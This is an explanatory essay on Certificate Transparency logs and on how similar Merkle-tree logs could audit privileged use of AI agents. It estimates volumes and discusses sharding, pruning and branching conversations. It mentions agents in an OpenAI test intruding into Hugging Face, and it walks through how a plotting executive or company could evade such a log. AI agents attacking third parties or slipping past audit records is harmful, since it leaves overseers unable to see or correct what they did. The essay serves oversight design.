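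In a year-long trial, Let's Encrypt recorded every certificate it issued in three new logs. McPherrin reports in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* that a single server handled the writing for each log. Valsorda estimated that his own log would cost about $10,000 a year. McPherrin expected the Let's Encrypt logs to cost more than that, but far less than Oak.

Another operator, TrustAsia, kept its old logs and put a file service in front of them. Yang (2026) explained in *Optimizing RFC 6962 CT Log Data Acquisition Efficiency* that monitors had been waiting longer for data as the logs grew. The service publishes only full files and no signed tree heads, so monitors still need the old interface for the newest entries.

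### Closing a log too early

The new logs are also split into shards. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*, each shard takes only certificates that expire within a certain period, so a certificate that expires in August 2026 belongs in the shard called 2026h2. Once every certificate in a shard has expired, browsers will reject them all, so the operator can shut the shard down.

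A log's operator and the browser makers have to agree on when the log can go offline. On 19 January 2026, Valsorda announced in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (2026) that he had taken his log for the second half of 2025 offline. Sixteen minutes later, Andrew Ayer replied that Chrome still listed it as usable. Chrome doesn't check that a certificate's expiry date falls within the period the log covers, so a certificate valid until 2027 could have been in the 2025 log, and Chrome would have accepted it.

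Valsorda asked how an offline log differed from a frozen one, since neither could gain entries. Ayer answered that a new monitor could no longer check an offline log's final entries for certificates that were still valid. This log had none, but monitors would raise alarms about the missing log, and frequent false alarms make people ignore real ones. Valsorda made the log readable again that evening. Joe DeBlasio of the Chrome team confirmed that operators may not close a log while Chrome lists it as usable. He said Chrome had been changing the status by hand and planned to do so automatically a week after a shard's period ends.

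Valsorda had also made an archive, but it exceeded the Internet Archive's limit of 1,100 gigabytes per item, so he offered it through the file-sharing system BitTorrent. Ayer didn't think monitors should have to use BitTorrent. Another participant, Kurt Roeckx, was still working through some of the 2025 logs but expected to give up because he lacked the resources.

In May 2026, DigiCert gave nine days' notice that it would close several of its old logs (Roos, 2026). Valsorda calculated that copying one of the newest shards would take 4 million requests, or about six weeks at one request a second. DigiCert postponed closing those shards and raised its request limit, and he copied two of them in four days. Without his objection, there might have been no full copy outside DigiCert.

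Closing logs also affects software that uses Chrome's published lists of logs. A program with an old list could start rejecting valid certificates once all the logs on that list have closed. In *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists*, a discussion from January 2026, the Chrome team said it would add two "mimic" logs to the lists to prevent this.

### Short proofs and long reading

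Proofs stay small even when a log is very large. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that a 1,024-byte proof can show that a certificate is in a log of 4.3 billion. Monitors, however, have to download every entry, and downloading 10 terabytes at 100 megabits a second takes more than nine days.

Merkle Tree Certificates, which a CA logs before signing, should reduce this work. In his 2025 talk, DeBlasio claimed that entries would be 11 times smaller than today's, and about 100 times smaller than today's format would be with post-quantum signatures. Each log would also need half as many entries, because CAs now usually log both a precertificate and the final certificate. Operators copy certificates from each other's logs, so a monitor that reads 14 logs may download 28 entries for the same certificate. With the new design it would download one, which explains DeBlasio's figure of "up to 28x"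 fewer entries across all logs. These figures are the designers' own estimates.

The new logs could also discard old entries, which the draft calls pruning. The operator keeps the hash of each discarded branch, so later proofs still work. For example, if a 13-entry log discards its first seven entries, the operator could keep the hashes H[0–3], H[4–5] and H[6]. The draft recommends discarding entries only some time after they expire, and gives six months as an example. It notes that a monitor starting today might then see only six months of a site's history. Browsers should also reject every discarded entry, so that its certificate can't come back into use.

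### What one entry should cover

Only one source here covers AI, and it is about customers' conversations, not privileged access. The volumes below are assumptions, and applying the lessons of web logs to them is an inference.

An AI company could log an entry for every token, request, conversation, session or grant of access. To compare these, suppose that the chief executive's 20,000 agents each make one request a minute for five hours. In *VCT*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their system with 4-kilobyte questions and 16-kilobyte answers, which made each exchange about 21 kilobytes including file details. At four bytes per token, each answer would have about 4,000 tokens.

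| One entry for each | Entries for the evening | Size of the hashes | What an entry can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token in an answer | 24 billion | 768 GB | that one fragment of a word is unchanged |
| Request | 6 million | 192 MB | that one question and its answer are unchanged |
| Conversation (one per agent) | 20,000 | 640 KB | what one agent did |
| Session | 1 | 32 bytes | that the evening's work took place |
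| Grant of access | at most 1 | 32 bytes | that the executive had permission |

Logging every token makes no sense, because the hashes would take up six times as much space as the conversations. Logging only grants of access is too coarse. If the executive received permission on 1 March for the whole month, the entry would not show whether they used the model on the evening of the 9th. Logging sessions suits a gate, which opens once per session. The company could keep hashes of individual requests in its private record and use them to show a committee one exchange without disclosing the rest.

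### Two estimates

Suppose a company logs every customer request and receives a billion a day. The hashes alone take 32 gigabytes a day, and a proof within one day's log takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. After a year the log would have 365 times as many entries, but a proof would need only nine more hashes.

In June 2025 all CAs together issued about 444,000 certificates an hour, according to figures that Benjamin and colleagues cite. A billion AI requests a day is about 94 times as many. Reading each day's log in files of 256 entries would take 3.9 million downloads, almost as many as for the DigiCert shard that Valsorda wanted to copy. At one download a second, that would take a monitor 45 days. With static files and no limit on the download rate, a monitor could read the day's 32 gigabytes at about 3 megabits a second, which a home internet connection can handle.

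But anyone who downloaded the whole log would have a billion hashes, which are meaningless without the conversations behind them. Those conversations would take up 21 terabytes a day, and only the company could read them. Hashes could have shown that nobody had altered the records OpenAI searched for signs of its agents' intrusions, but OpenAI would still have had to do the search, which cost more than $500,000 a day.

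Suppose the company logs only privileged sessions, and 5,000 employees start 20 each per day. That makes 100,000 entries, about as many as the certificate logs received every 14 minutes in 2025. A proof takes 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. If each entry has 200 bytes of readable fields, the day's log is 20 megabytes. A laptop could check it against published rules in seconds, but reading every entry, at ten seconds each, would take 35 people working eight hours. Software would have to select the entries for people to review, and a rule that flagged one in a thousand would still leave 100 a day.

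These numbers could go out of date quickly. If sessions grew a hundredfold in six months, as the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to internal code did, the log would gain 10 million entries a day. A proof would need seven more hashes, but monitors would have a hundred times as much to read.

### One person and a thousand agents

If every session used 1,000 agents and each agent had its own entry, the 100,000 entries would become 100 million. The company could instead write one entry per session that includes the number of agents.

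If one person runs 1,000 agents, a single log entry is easier to judge because a reader sees at once that they all belong to one person. Separate entries are mixed with other people's, so a reader has to recognise that they belong together. But separate entries make omissions easier to catch, because an auditor who samples the company's jobs has 1,000 chances to find a missing one.

The company could have both advantages by building a small Merkle tree for each session, with one hash per agent, and putting the tree's top hash in the session's closing entry. An auditor who found agent 613 running could then ask for proof that it was part of a logged session. The proof would need 27 hashes, ten from the session's tree and 17 from the public log. A single log of 100 million entries would need the same number, but here the public would have only 100,000 entries to read.

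The company would also need a rule for agents that start other agents or work together. A log of the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion could have shown one test, 1,200 agents or 70,000 messages. The simplest rule would count every agent in the session of the person who started the first one. The count would still have been about 1,200 whether or not the agents had attacked anyone.

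### Conversations that branch

A log of conversations also has to handle changes users make. A user can ask for a new answer or rewrite an earlier question, and the conversation then continues in two versions. Users can also delete conversations. Xing and colleagues designed Verifiable Conversation Transcript (VCT) to record these changes so that neither the user nor the AI company can later misrepresent them.

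VCT has three layers. In the first, each question and its answer form one record, which includes the hash of the record before it:

```
record hash = Hash(previous record's hash || question || answer
                   || model settings || files || time)
```

The last hash in a branch therefore depends on everything earlier in that branch. The second layer is a Merkle tree for each conversation, whose leaves are the last hashes of the conversation's branches. The third is a Merkle tree for the whole account, built from the top hashes of the conversation trees. The user and the company both sign the account's top hash.

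Suppose a user asks three questions, then goes back and rewrites the second. The conversation's tree now has two leaves, one for the original third record and one for the rewritten second. If the user continues the original branch with a fourth question, the hash of the fourth record replaces that of the third. A consistency proof would fail here, because an old leaf has changed even though nobody has done anything wrong. Deletion also replaces a leaf:

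```
deleted conversation = Hash("DEL_SESSION" || old top hash || time)
```

VCT lets old leaves change but defines which changes are legitimate, so it is not append-only in CT's sense. The user's device checks each change against the last account hash it accepted. The user's devices also compare signed hashes with each other, so that the company can't show them different histories.

Hashes and signatures added only 0.9% to the storage for exchanges of 21 kilobytes. Adding to a conversation took about 9 milliseconds in an account with 20 conversations, not counting time spent on the network or running the model. The largest test had only 500 exchanges.

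VCT's main weakness for privileged access is that both signatures could come from the same side. VCT protects a user and a company from each other, and Xing and colleagues' security analysis does not cover malicious collusion. If the user is the chief executive, he may also control the company's signing key, and the two parties can agree to delete or rewrite whatever they like.

A log of privileged access could handle branches without replacing existing entries by recording events instead of the current state of each conversation. Each exchange would be a new entry that references the entry it follows. Two entries that follow the same one would form a branch, and a deletion would be another entry. Ordinary consistency proofs would then work, and outside auditors could sign the log. Because every request would add an entry, the company would probably keep the detailed tree private and put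 its top hash in the public log every few minutes.

### A pattern split between logs

An AI company with a large log would probably split it too. Certificates can be divided by expiry date, but sessions don't have one, so the company would have to divide its log another way, and some ways would help a plotter.

Sharding by date does the least harm, provided the old shards stay readable. If the company copied the draft's example and discarded entries after six months, the executive's session of 9 March would disappear in September, two months before the election. A web log can safely discard expired certificates because browsers won't accept them, but a list of weaknesses in an election authority's computers remains useful until somebody fixes them. Keeping the entries would also take little storage. At 20 megabytes a day, ten years of privileged sessions would take up about 73 gigabytes,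 less than a tenth of the size of the Tuscolo archive.

Sharding by model would be worse. If the limit is 5,000 agents without safeguards, the executive could run 4,000 on each of two models, and neither shard would show a violation. Someone who read both shards could add up the agents only if the executive had the same code name in each. A single log would be simpler, and one with 100,000 entries a day hardly needs splitting.

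Each company would most likely keep its own log. The plotter could then use one company's model to find weaknesses and another's to write the code that exploits them. Code names from different companies would not match, and a shared code name would let each company see what its rivals' staff were doing. An auditor who worked for both companies could compare the names privately, if its contracts allowed that.

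However the log is divided, the company shouldn't be free to choose a shard for each session. Chrome's failure to check expiry dates against a shard's period shows that such a rule needs someone to enforce it. A gate could refuse any session whose entry was in the wrong shard. Auditors should also have a complete copy of a shard before the company closes it. Otherwise, a company that wanted to get rid of an old shard could announce its closure and limit readers to one file a second, which could prevent them from copying it in time.

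### What a list of hashes shows

The company will want to publish as little as possible about each session. What outsiders can check depends on how much that is. Here are four levels for a log of 100,000 sessions a day, assuming 50 exchanges in each session:

| Published | Size per day | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Signed tree heads only | a few kilobytes, if hourly | how many entries the company claims and, if it supplies proofs, that the log has only grown |
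| One hash per session | 3.2 MB | the same without the company's help, and whether a record disclosed later is genuine |
| Hash and short fields | 20 MB | also whether sessions follow the published rules, and one user's total if code names stay the same |
| Complete transcripts | 105 GB | what the agents did, but at the cost of secrets and privacy |

If the company publishes only tree heads, outsiders depend on it for every proof. Publishing the hashes as well lets anyone rebuild the tree and compute the proofs themselves.

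Outsiders can learn little from a list of hashes beyond the number of entries. A jump from 100,000 to 120,000 on the night of 9 March might interest them, but the company could hide such jumps by logging empty records on quiet days, since their hashes would look like any others. Outsiders also can't tell whether the company still has the record behind a hash, so auditors would need to request some records at random.

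If a CA won't show an entry in its Merkle Tree Certificate log, a browser maker can block the entry by number. This works because somebody still has to present the certificate to a browser. By the time an AI company fails to produce a session's record, the session is over, so blocking its number achieves nothing. Auditors would therefore need their encrypted copy of the request before the session starts.
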